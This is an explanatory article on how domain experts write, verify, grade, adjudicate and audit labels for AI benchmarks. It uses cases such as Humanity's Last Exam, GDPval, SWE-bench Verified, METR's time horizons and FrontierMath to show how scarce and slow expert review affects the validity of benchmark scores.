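# Expert review and the validity of human labels in AI evaluations

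## What do experts contribute to an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation tests a model on a set of questions or tasks. Its makers compare each response with a standard of correctness and report the outcome as a number, usually the percentage the model got right. When many researchers adopt the same tasks and scoring rule to compare models, they call the evaluation a benchmark. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and Reuel, Hardy and colleagues note in *BetterBench* that regulators rely on benchmarks too, citing the EU's AI Act and the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

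Any literate adult can supply the correct answers for a spelling test, but in organic chemistry or contract law the standard of correctness comes from people with years of training, and the score can be no better than their work. An *item* is one question or task, with everything needed to score it. A *label* is the judgement that decides the score, which can be a reference answer, a category, or a grade for a response. The *reference answer* is the one the evaluation treats as correct, and the reference answers together form the *answer key*. A *domain expert* is a person trained in the item's own subfield who could establish the right answer without seeing it first. A physics professor who checks a question on bird anatomy is an expert, but not a domain expert for that question.

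### One item, from draft to score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes every step an item goes through for the benchmark of the same name (HLE). HLE is a public set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. One contributor asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and the model has to answer with a number.

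Contributors submit each question with a reference answer, a rationale explaining the solution, the academic subject, and their name and affiliation. Software then puts the question to several leading models. A short-answer question is rejected if any of them answers it correctly. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went on to reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round of review, one to three reviewers score each question and suggest changes. In the second, the organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers choose the questions for the benchmark.

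When a new model later takes the test, it writes an explanation, a final answer and its confidence in that answer. The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is correct. Here it is another language model, o3-mini, which is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. It compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns yes or no. The tested model's accuracy is the share of items that receive a yes.

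The grader cannot correct a wrong reference answer, so someone has to find the error and fix the key. After HLE's release, its organisers invited the public to report such errors. If the key to the hummingbird question gives the wrong number of tendons, a correct answer scores zero and the contributor's wrong answer scores one until the key is fixed. The difficulty filter makes this problem somewhat worse because it keeps questions on which models contradict the key, whether the question is hard or the key is wrong.

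### Five jobs for experts

Experts can write an evaluation's questions, since they know which ones a practitioner would find worth asking and which details change the answer. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into tasks. A careless writer may leave out an assumption, so that a question has two defensible answers but the answer key lists only one, or may write a question that tests something other than the intended skill, such as the ability to find a web page.

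"Verifying" can mean very different amounts of work. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later re-examination of HLE, makes three yes-or-no judgements: whether the problem is well posed, whether the answer is right, and whether the rationale is right. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), another reasoning benchmark, 17 experts removed trivial questions, confirmed that each answer was well defined and checked the reasoning behind it. They spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality assurance, or about two hours for each of the 449 questions that remained. HLE's first-round reviewers were told that a question takes three to five minutes, and they did not have to verify a solution that would take longer than five, a limit that Phan and colleagues acknowledge. In five minutes a reviewer can spot a badly posed question but cannot redo a long derivation, so a wrong answer with a plausible rationale is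 likely to pass.

**Grading.** A rule or a model can do most of the grading when answers are short. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. But exact matching can't grade a legal brief or a slide deck. In GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues), professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work side by side, and each comparison took over an hour. A poor grader rewards length, polish or a familiar style instead of substance. Hiding the source of each piece helps, but imperfectly. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models by their style, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

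When reviewers disagree, another expert **adjudicates**. For HLE-Verified, outside specialists judged each part of an item, and internal experts then weighed those verdicts, along with evidence from models, and decided what to keep. The way a project settles disputes can change its results considerably. In an audit of HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement with the answer key at about 18% when several reviewers took part and the question's author could reply. Counting every question to which a single reviewer objected would have raised the figure to 25%. In several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, which is a good reason to adjudicate. But an author can also persuade a reviewer to drop a correct objection. Bad adjudication replaces one person's opinion with another's and removes the record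 of the disagreement.

**Auditing.** An audit is an expert check of labels already in use, and it is the only one of the five jobs that measures how well people did the others. HLE's organisers, for instance, recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The choice of sample strongly affects which errors an audit can find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, used an automated pipeline to flag suspect tasks from models' attempts and the traces of their failures. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good work. However, an audit that looked only at failures would miss every *shared error*, a case in which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because that answer is marked correct.

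### Reliability and validity

Labels are *reliable* if repeating the labelling gives the same result, whether the same person or a colleague repeats it. A label is *valid* if it is correct, and a score is valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists, and now AI researchers, call the validity of a score *construct validity*.

A benchmark may not support the claim based on it, even if every label is correct. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The claim is the conclusion about reasoning drawn from the results. Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants sit without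 calculators, as an example of a task that can be too narrow for the claim. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Checking the answers would not reveal this problem, but an expert who knew why the setters chose those numbers might notice it.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data, but annotators can also agree because they share a prejudice. Reliability can be a tempting substitute for validity because it is easier to measure, requiring only a second reviewer.

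In the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for example, a model reads the description of a fault in a real software project and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and OpenAI kept 500. One of the 500 comes from a code change that repaired three separate faults in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library. OpenAI later noticed that the description covers only one of these faults, while the tests check all three. A model that does exactly what the description requires will therefore fail every time the tests run, so the verdict is reliable but wrong. Three qualified reviewers had looked at this problem, and it still stayed in the set. When OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, it found faulty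 tests in more than half.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters reviewers. Two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither has read the items. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. To calculate chance agreement, Cohen assumed that each reviewer keeps the same proportions of yes and no but assigns them at random. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this an "always guess" model.

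Suppose two reviewers check whether reference answers are correct. They agree on 85% of items, and each says yes to 80%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both would say no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. This counts as "moderate" agreement under a common convention, though its cut-off points are not based on evidence.

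Most of the 85% agreement comes from answers that both reviewers accepted. If they checked 200 items at these rates, both accepted the reference answer on 145, both rejected it on 25, and they split over the other 30. Each reviewer rejected 40 answers, and the other agreed with only 25 of those rejections. Their agreement is good on answers that look fine but much weaker on answers that one of them thinks wrong, which are the ones the check is meant to find.

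Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be too large, because reviewers do not really guess on easy items. Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels fall in one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. One checklist item had 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.027. Kappa could not be estimated for five other items because every rater gave the same rating every time. Readers therefore need the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

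Kappa also assumes *independent labels*, meaning that each reviewer labels an item before seeing anyone else's label or a machine's. A second reviewer who sees the first one's label and approves it without judging the item pushes kappa towards 1 without adding any information.

### Provable answers and professional judgement

Some items, such as computing an integral or writing a program to sort a list, have answers that a competent person can prove or test. When reviewers disagree about such an item, at least one of them has made a mistake, and one expert's correct derivation should determine the label even if most reviewers chose a different answer.

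Other items rest on professional judgement, so experts may disagree without any of them being wrong. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of judging whether a legal claim is likely to succeed. Frivolous claims and obviously strong ones are easy to judge, but equally competent lawyers may reasonably differ on the claims in between. GDPval has no answer key for a similar reason. Its labels are preferences between two pieces of work, and its experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. For a simple choice between two options, with chance agreement at 50%, that would be a kappa of 0.42. Much of the remaining 29% may be real difference of opinion about what good work looks like, so it should not be treated as an error rate.

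Benchmark designers often delete disputed items because, without a firm right answer, they have nothing to score a model against. But Guha and colleagues point out that in law the disputed cases are often the most complex and interesting, so a benchmark without them tests models on the easier part of legal work. They suggest scoring the arguments a model gives for each side instead of its prediction. That seems right for law, though it brings back free-text answers, which lawyers have to read and grade.

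Many items fall between the two types. HLE bars subjective questions, but Phan and colleagues explain that some of its multiple-choice items require choosing the most plausible option, and that they had to make this clear to the auditors. Other HLE items draw on the contributor's own experiments. These have a definite answer, but an outside reviewer can rarely confirm it from the literature. HLE's instructions allow for this by letting a reviewer mark an item "unsure" if the answer is unconvincing or the person who submitted it seems suspicious.

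## Why are qualified reviewers scarce and slow?

A reviewer who marks an item "unsure" may know the subject well but lack the one piece of knowledge the item depends on. Experts specialize in narrow areas, so a physicist who studies superconductors may never have learned the methods used to study black holes. An audit of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, lacked suitable experts for 14 of 70 problems.

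Skilled people can work much more slowly on unfamiliar material, even within their own trade. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, timed hired programmers as they fixed problems in METR's own code. The contractors were skilled but didn't know the project, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A reviewer from a neighbouring field is in much the same position, and can either spend hours learning the background or judge the answer by whether it sounds right.

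Some projects get around the shortage of specialists by reusing answers that specialists have already given. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests AI agents that work in electronic health records, and its 100 cases span 21 medical specialties, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Only 11 clinicians validated the cases, eight in internal medicine and the other three in cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. This was workable because each case came from an electronic consultation that a board-certified subspecialist had already answered. The 11 clinicians checked that the benchmark's instructions and scoring points matched the subspecialist's answer, that the reasoning made clinical sense, and that nothing in the task endangered a patient. Generalists can reasonably do these checks, but a general internist would probably miss a subtle mistake by the subspecialist about a rare kidney disease.

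### Harder items and longer checks

An evaluation is of little use to researchers once every model passes it, so its makers have to keep writing harder items. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI laboratories. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business news report, describes how he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT, and gets an answer within half an hour. Someone then has to check that answer. Any mathematics teacher can do this for school algebra, but for a problem at the edge of a research field, there may be only a few dozen people in the world who can, including the person who wrote it.

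Most professional work is hard to check, unlike the factoring of a very large number, which can take a computer years to do but only one multiplication to confirm. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2025), a benchmark of long professional writing tasks, cites a figure of over 10 hours for a proficient lawyer to summarise a complex legal case, because the lawyer has to follow the court's docket and review tens to hundreds of filings. A second lawyer could compare each sentence of the summary with its source filing fairly quickly, but would have to read the filings too to find out whether the summary omits something important. The scoring rubric for this task, which lists 26 points that a summary should cover, took another 10 hours or more of expert effort, though it serves all 100 cases in the set.

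Older expert benchmarks mostly avoided the cost of grading. Ruan and colleagues observe that GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 2023, and similar tests favoured multiple-choice or short answers, which are easy to evaluate but less realistic. With that format, experts write and check the answer key once, and a computer can then score every later model for almost nothing.

GDPval has no answer key, so experts have to grade every attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues tested each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took somewhat more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model takes about a year of full-time work for one person, and that work has to be repeated for every new model. Guha and colleagues see the same difficulty in law, where researchers can run an expert-graded evaluation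 only a few times while developers keep replacing the models.

### Measured times and prices

The time an expert needs depends mostly on what the judgement involves. For *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis benchmarks, three clinical doctoral students analysed questions alongside pairs of model responses. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 clinicians to write rubrics for an AI system's notes on medical appointments. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench, physicians created 80 cases and two reviewers checked each one.

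| Work | Expert time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a medical question and two responses (*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*) | about 2 minutes | $14 for about an hour's work |
| Write a rubric for a clinical note (Shah and colleagues) | about 18 minutes | about $30 |
| Create a health case and review it twice (*JHealthBench-L*) | 60 minutes (planned) | about 11,000 yen |
| Grade a piece of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes | $86 |
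| Do that professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 minutes | $361 |
| Summarise a complex legal case (Ruan and colleagues) | over 10 hours | not stated |

In GDPval, grading took about a quarter as long as doing the work, but at 109 minutes each, two gradings still take a reviewer most of a morning. The 109 minutes come from each expert's first encounter with a task, so they include reading the request and its reference files. Grading a second response to the same task should be faster.

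The rubric figure looks low partly because it counts only the rubrics used in the benchmark. The clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed an automatic check and only 1,646 went into the benchmark. To pass, a rubric had to lead an AI grader to score its author's favorite note above their least favorite, no matter which of three scoring runs were compared. The clinicians logged 919 hours, or about 34 minutes for each rubric in the benchmark. For 20 people over five months, that is roughly two hours per person per week, which is probably realistic for people who also see patients.

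HealthBench itself needed far more people. Its 262 physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that they produced 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician. Checking the automatic grader was another large effort. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health answers, uses HealthBench's file of 60,896 physician grades for 29,511 model responses, or about two grades per response. Those grades cover only 34 criteria shared across conversations, because grading responses on tens of thousands of individual criteria would have taken physicians much more work.

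### Human baselines need the same people

Evaluators also need experts to attempt the tasks. A *human baseline* records how well or how quickly people do on the same items as the model. METR relies on baselines because it measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculates the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.

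The people who can check a solution to a difficult machine-learning task are largely the people who can complete the task themselves. Doing the whole task to provide a human baseline takes more of their time than a review would. For its 2025 study, METR collected over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Many were attempts at very short tasks that almost everyone completed. On the longer software and research tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Most of the longer tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, for which it used 140 skilled people, according to *Think Fast* (2026).

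In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than in the smaller set. The other 26 have estimated times. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality-assurance tests (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

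Money alone doesn't seem to explain this gap. One successful eight-hour attempt at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take 208 hours, or about 400 if half the attempts failed, and METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselines by the time of the 2025 study. But more people fail at long tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. A task that takes 20 hours would then rarely get a successful baseline. Even with a higher limit, METR would need people able to finish and willing to give up several days.

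The same contributor's task never had a successful baseline. Its estimated time came mainly from the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Errors like these mattered little in 2025. When the contributor removed every task with an estimated time and repeated METR's analysis, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models almost never solved those tasks. The errors matter more for stronger models. In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval reaching 729 minutes, which extends into the task lengths for which most human times are estimates.

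AI is making human baselines harder to collect. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that engineers who now work with AI every day have become slower without it, so their unaided times can't be compared with those from a few years ago. The essay quotes a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Evaluators have a similar worry about labels, because an expert who asks a chatbot first isn't labeling independently.

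### The market for expert hours

Specialists who could review evaluations usually have full-time jobs, and AI laboratories want their spare hours too. Much of the hiring is done through companies such as Mercor, a San Francisco startup that recruits professionals for AI work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of them, a paediatric hospital doctor, spends 10 hours a week on this work. Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, now claims a network of more than 100,000.

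Their main product is training data, but making it is almost the same work as making an evaluation. Dagens PS describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers. When a laboratory hires a cardiologist to do this, the cardiologist has less time to check answer keys.

Pay varies widely. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and reports an average of $111 across its experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The average AI trainer earns far less, about $31 an hour, according to data Mercor compiled from salary websites. Not everyone receives the advertised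 rates. Dagens PS mentions complaints about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere, and describes one worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid work over cheating accusations the worker denied.

University researchers often pay much less. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, recruited people who had or nearly had a doctorate in computer science at $30 to $40 an hour, after screening questions and paid 90-minute interviews. *ProMedical* (2026), a project on medical language models, paid licensed physicians with at least five years of clinical practice $4 per item, which it describes as well above the usual price for text annotation. $4 buys just over two minutes of a doctor's time at the lowest rate Mercor advertises. Doctors' pay differs greatly between countries, so this may have been a reasonable offer where the physicians lived,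 but paying per item always rewards speed.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated GDPval's cost of $86 per grading from median wages, which works out at about $47 an hour. They acknowledge that graders this experienced probably cost more. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, a 109-minute grading would cost about $200.

Some experts want something other than money. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The experts, teaching consultants at the same university, took part because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. They still grew tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about having their knowledge built into the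 system. When expert examples ran short, the developers produced more from the ones they had, a technique called data augmentation.

### Hazardous and confidential items

In biology and cybersecurity, reviewers must be vetted as well as skilled. An item that tests whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a power company may itself contain information that should not spread. Its makers can't post it on an open job platform, and they need to check who reviewers are before sharing it. Candidates who fail a check or decline one shrink an already small pool. Even for ordinary office work, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of professional experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities should require at least as much.

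Evaluators also keep harmless items secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well. This is another reason to limit the number of reviewers, and secrecy depends heavily on trust. The HCAST contributor points out that METR could not have known if the contributor had reused ideas from a supposedly private task elsewhere. One of the METR study's authors replied that he wished he had 170 high-quality private tasks, but there had not been enough time to make them.

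Lawyers' everyday judgements about contracts and disputes would make excellent labels, but Guha and colleagues note that attorney-client privilege covers much of this material, so law firms can't freely share it. Benchmark makers have to pay lawyers to make similar judgements again on documents that can be shared.

### What higher pay can buy

The shortage of qualified reviewers is partly a result of low pay. Mercor's growth shows that many professionals will do the work for good pay. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works through the company, told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matches his medical pay and that working for it full time would double his income. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. A project that can't find enough physicians at $4 per item should probably offer more.

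Spending more can also allow more careful review. An evaluator can pay for the full two hours that an item needs, hire a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's label, or compensate a surgeon for a cancelled clinic. But extra hours help little if the reviewer doesn't use them to think. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it had caught some of them using AI to write the critiques of AI they were paid to write.

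Training can widen the pool of reviewers when the task is narrow and repeats many times. For CUAD, a benchmark on the clauses of commercial contracts, law students trained for 70 to 100 hours and then helped label 500 contracts under attorneys' supervision, producing 13,000 expert annotations. The project relied on volunteers, and its organisers conservatively estimate that it would otherwise have cost over $2 million, or about $150 per annotation. Guha and colleagues conclude from costs like these that legal benchmarks tend to reflect the interests of the institutions that can afford them.

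Nobody can train a specialist in a small research field in 100 hours, though. Suppose 30 people in the world can check a certain kind of item, and each will spend two hours a week on it at the going rate. That gives all evaluations and laboratories 60 hours a week to share. Doubling the pay might persuade the specialists to give four hours each, but at some point they will want to get on with their own research. After that, a higher offer from one buyer mostly takes hours from another. Foody says the laboratories' demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, since he sells access to those experts, but if he is even roughly right, an evaluator with a university budget is bidding against some of the richest companies in the world for the same specialists.

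Higher pay should eventually draw more people into such fields, but slowly. An evaluator who needs to hire someone next month with as much experience as GDPval's experts has to find a person who has already worked in the field for years.

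## How does limited review delay an evaluation, and what gets cut?

Once an evaluator has found qualified reviewers, the release date depends on how many hours they can spare. For example, if two experts independently spend an hour on each of 500 items, their reviews take 1,000 hours. If they disagree about a fifth of the items and another expert spends an hour settling each dispute, the total rises to 1,100 hours. A team of four experts who each give five hours a week would need 55 weeks to finish.

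If each review takes five minutes and nobody adjudicates, the same set takes about 83 hours to review, and the team finishes in just over four weeks. Either way, the organisers can truthfully report that two experts reviewed every item.

Hard items can take an expert much longer than an hour. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Suppose two reviewers solved each of 50 such problems from scratch, and each spent 16 hours per problem. The same four experts would need 80 weeks, even though this set is one-tenth the size of the earlier one.

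### The slowest subfield sets the date

Suppose 50 of the 500 items belong to a subfield that only one of the four experts knows. At an hour each, they take that person 10 weeks, and nobody else can give a second opinion because the other three could only guess. The 10 weeks fit within a 55-week project if the specialist starts early, but hiring more generalists won't shorten them. With 20 extra generalists, the team would finish the other 450 items in under nine weeks and then wait for the specialist. If the subfield had 150 items, the specialist would need 30 weeks.

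The 1,100 hours also exclude rework. A reviewer who finds a mistake sends the item back to its writer, and the corrected version needs fresh reviews. If a fifth of the items go back once, the repeat reviews add 200 hours, or another 10 weeks, not counting the writers' time. Disputes also come late, since nobody knows that two reviewers disagree until both have finished. They tend to go to the most qualified person, who probably already has the longest queue.

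Even small projects have this trouble. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, mostly during a three-day workshop. A language model then reviewed every question and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. The organisers emailed the question writers, who revised 12 question statements, and three questions were removed. The writers corrected four more answers while the models were being tested, changing three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

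### How long a benchmark stays useful

Developers keep releasing models while reviewers work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model performance. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that rate, about eight models would take the lead during a 55-week review. But a new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so it matters more how long a benchmark stays hard enough to tell models apart.

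Epoch AI completed the 50 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the set, on 30 June 2025, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, and launched the tier soon after, in July. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in many of the problems. Epoch AI said it would publish updated scores only "after completing a thorough human review". The wait lasted a month, until Epoch AI released a new version of Tier 4 on 12 June with 12 problems corrected and seven removed.

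Two days later, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, reported a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the corrected tier, which left about five problems unsolved and little more to measure. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98%, and the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The corrected set had been in use for about three months, after about eleven months of using the faulty one.

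A project can move much faster if experts work on it full time. The 1,100 hours in the illustration would take 28 suitable experts one 40-hour week. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, took a similar approach to grading AI-written proofs of ten unpublished research results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day meeting of referees at Harvard in June 2026. Thirty referees graded 39 solutions, with at least two referees per solution. If they all worked eight-hour days, they spent about 12 hours in total on each solution. A typical mathematical proof spends half a year or more in review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

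The speed came from paying people, gathering them in one place and keeping the test small. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees per problem, and they tested only four AI systems. First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* had warned that "logistical constraints" would limit the number of systems, though it did not name grading as the cause. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", so an organiser can't count on 30 specialists agreeing to do it every seven weeks.

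### What teams cut

Most teams therefore check less than they would like. They don't always give lack of time as the reason, but each of the following cuts saves expert hours.

The easiest way to shorten a review is to spend less time on each item. Phan and colleagues had about 13,000 questions to screen for Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewing each question once for an hour would have taken 13,000 hours, and their five-minute limit cut a single round to about 1,100. A volunteer project probably could not have managed hour-long reviews of that many questions, but the organisers could have accepted fewer.

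A second review also takes more expert time. Abouzaid and colleagues gave every AI-written proof at least two referees, but each human reference solution had only one, whom the problem's author had suggested. Other teams use a language model as the second reader. *ProofLoom* (2026) presents a system that translates research-level mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One human expert and one language model separately rated how faithfully each of 105 outputs represented its source. Where they agreed, the human's rating stood. This saves a second expert's time on those cases, but if the human and the model make the same mistake, no other expert checks the rating.

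Third, teams cut coverage. For *HLE-Verified*, experts repaired flawed questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could settle correctness reliably. They left 689 of the 2,500 questions marked "uncertain", each tagged with the kind of specialist who might resolve it. This is more honest than guessing, and a later team can use the tags to recruit reviewers. But scoring models only on the certified questions changes the test, because they include less of the material that the available experts couldn't judge.

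Designers can also narrow coverage before writing any items, as the makers of the older multiple-choice tests did. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by Greg Burnham that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four properties: being text only, quick to complete, easy to grade, and something human experts do better than models. A designer without enough graders will want to keep the easy grading.

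A team skips adjudication when it keeps only the items on which reviewers agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses First Proof's referee reports to test programs that look for errors in proofs. From the 39 solutions, it first dropped all of one system's, on the advice of First Proof's organisers, because they contained so many errors. It then dropped every solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16, three of them correct. Since the excluded system had submitted at most ten solutions, the second step must have removed at least 13. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the set has lost its disputed cases, the same loss that Guha and colleagues see in law. Adjudicated labels were available, because First Proof's editors had already read the conflicting reports and given each solution a single verdict.

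Finally, experts may approve or edit labels a machine has drafted instead of labelling first-hand. The Leipzig organisers did this for a minor label, each question's research area, which Claude Opus 4.7 assigned and the authors checked. This was a sensible place to save time because it matters little whether a question counts as combinatorics or graph theory.

The university team that Szymanski and colleagues observed went further and took experts out of most of the scoring. At first the experts rated the chatbot's answers themselves, but reading each conversation in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving and justifying a rating soon proved too tedious. The developers took over because they thought they had worked with the experts long enough to know what the experts would say. They also used a language model as a judge and adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer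 to the human ones, but its scores could still change when they added to the prompt. The team also lacked the time to directly evaluate the 1,000 synthetic training dialogues it had made from just over 130 expert dialogues.

First Proof's initial round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Its organisers relied on a public message board, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, so they recruited referees for the second round. In the third round, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an admittedly partial result received zero for correctness. Developers could therefore lose points for submitting long, plausible but wrong solutions that waste referees' time.

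### Releasing early and correcting in public

Organisers can also publish first and fix mistakes as people find them, which avoids the risk that models catch up during a long review. With the Leipzig questions, 41 of the 100 were still unsolved on 13 May 2026, after one attempt by each of ten models. By 2 June only two were, but the later runs allowed more attempts and used stronger settings, so the drop does not measure three weeks of progress in AI. But in late September, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions in a single run with web search and code. A year of careful review would have removed errors from the questions, but by then the best models could already have answered most of them.

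Corrections can take little work if the organisers have kept the models' answers. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems that Epoch AI identified in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade the old solutions. The other was in the problem statement, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI therefore re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only two of them solved the corrected problem.

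The harm from early errors depends on how people use the scores. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from Backlist, a feed that relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that the June correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Someone using the uncorrected version to choose between two models would have lost little, but anyone using it to judge whether a model could do research mathematics would have seen scores that were too low for most of a year. In a test of dangerous capabilities, scores that are too low are worse than scores that are too high, because a developer might release a model with too few safeguards.

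Public correction also requires somebody to notice the errors. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the benchmark's first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had told its makers. The problem's author confirmed the mistake in a reply. If readers missed an error in the most visible problem, they will probably miss many in less prominent ones. Just 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath are public, so only Epoch AI and the few others with access can check and fix the rest.

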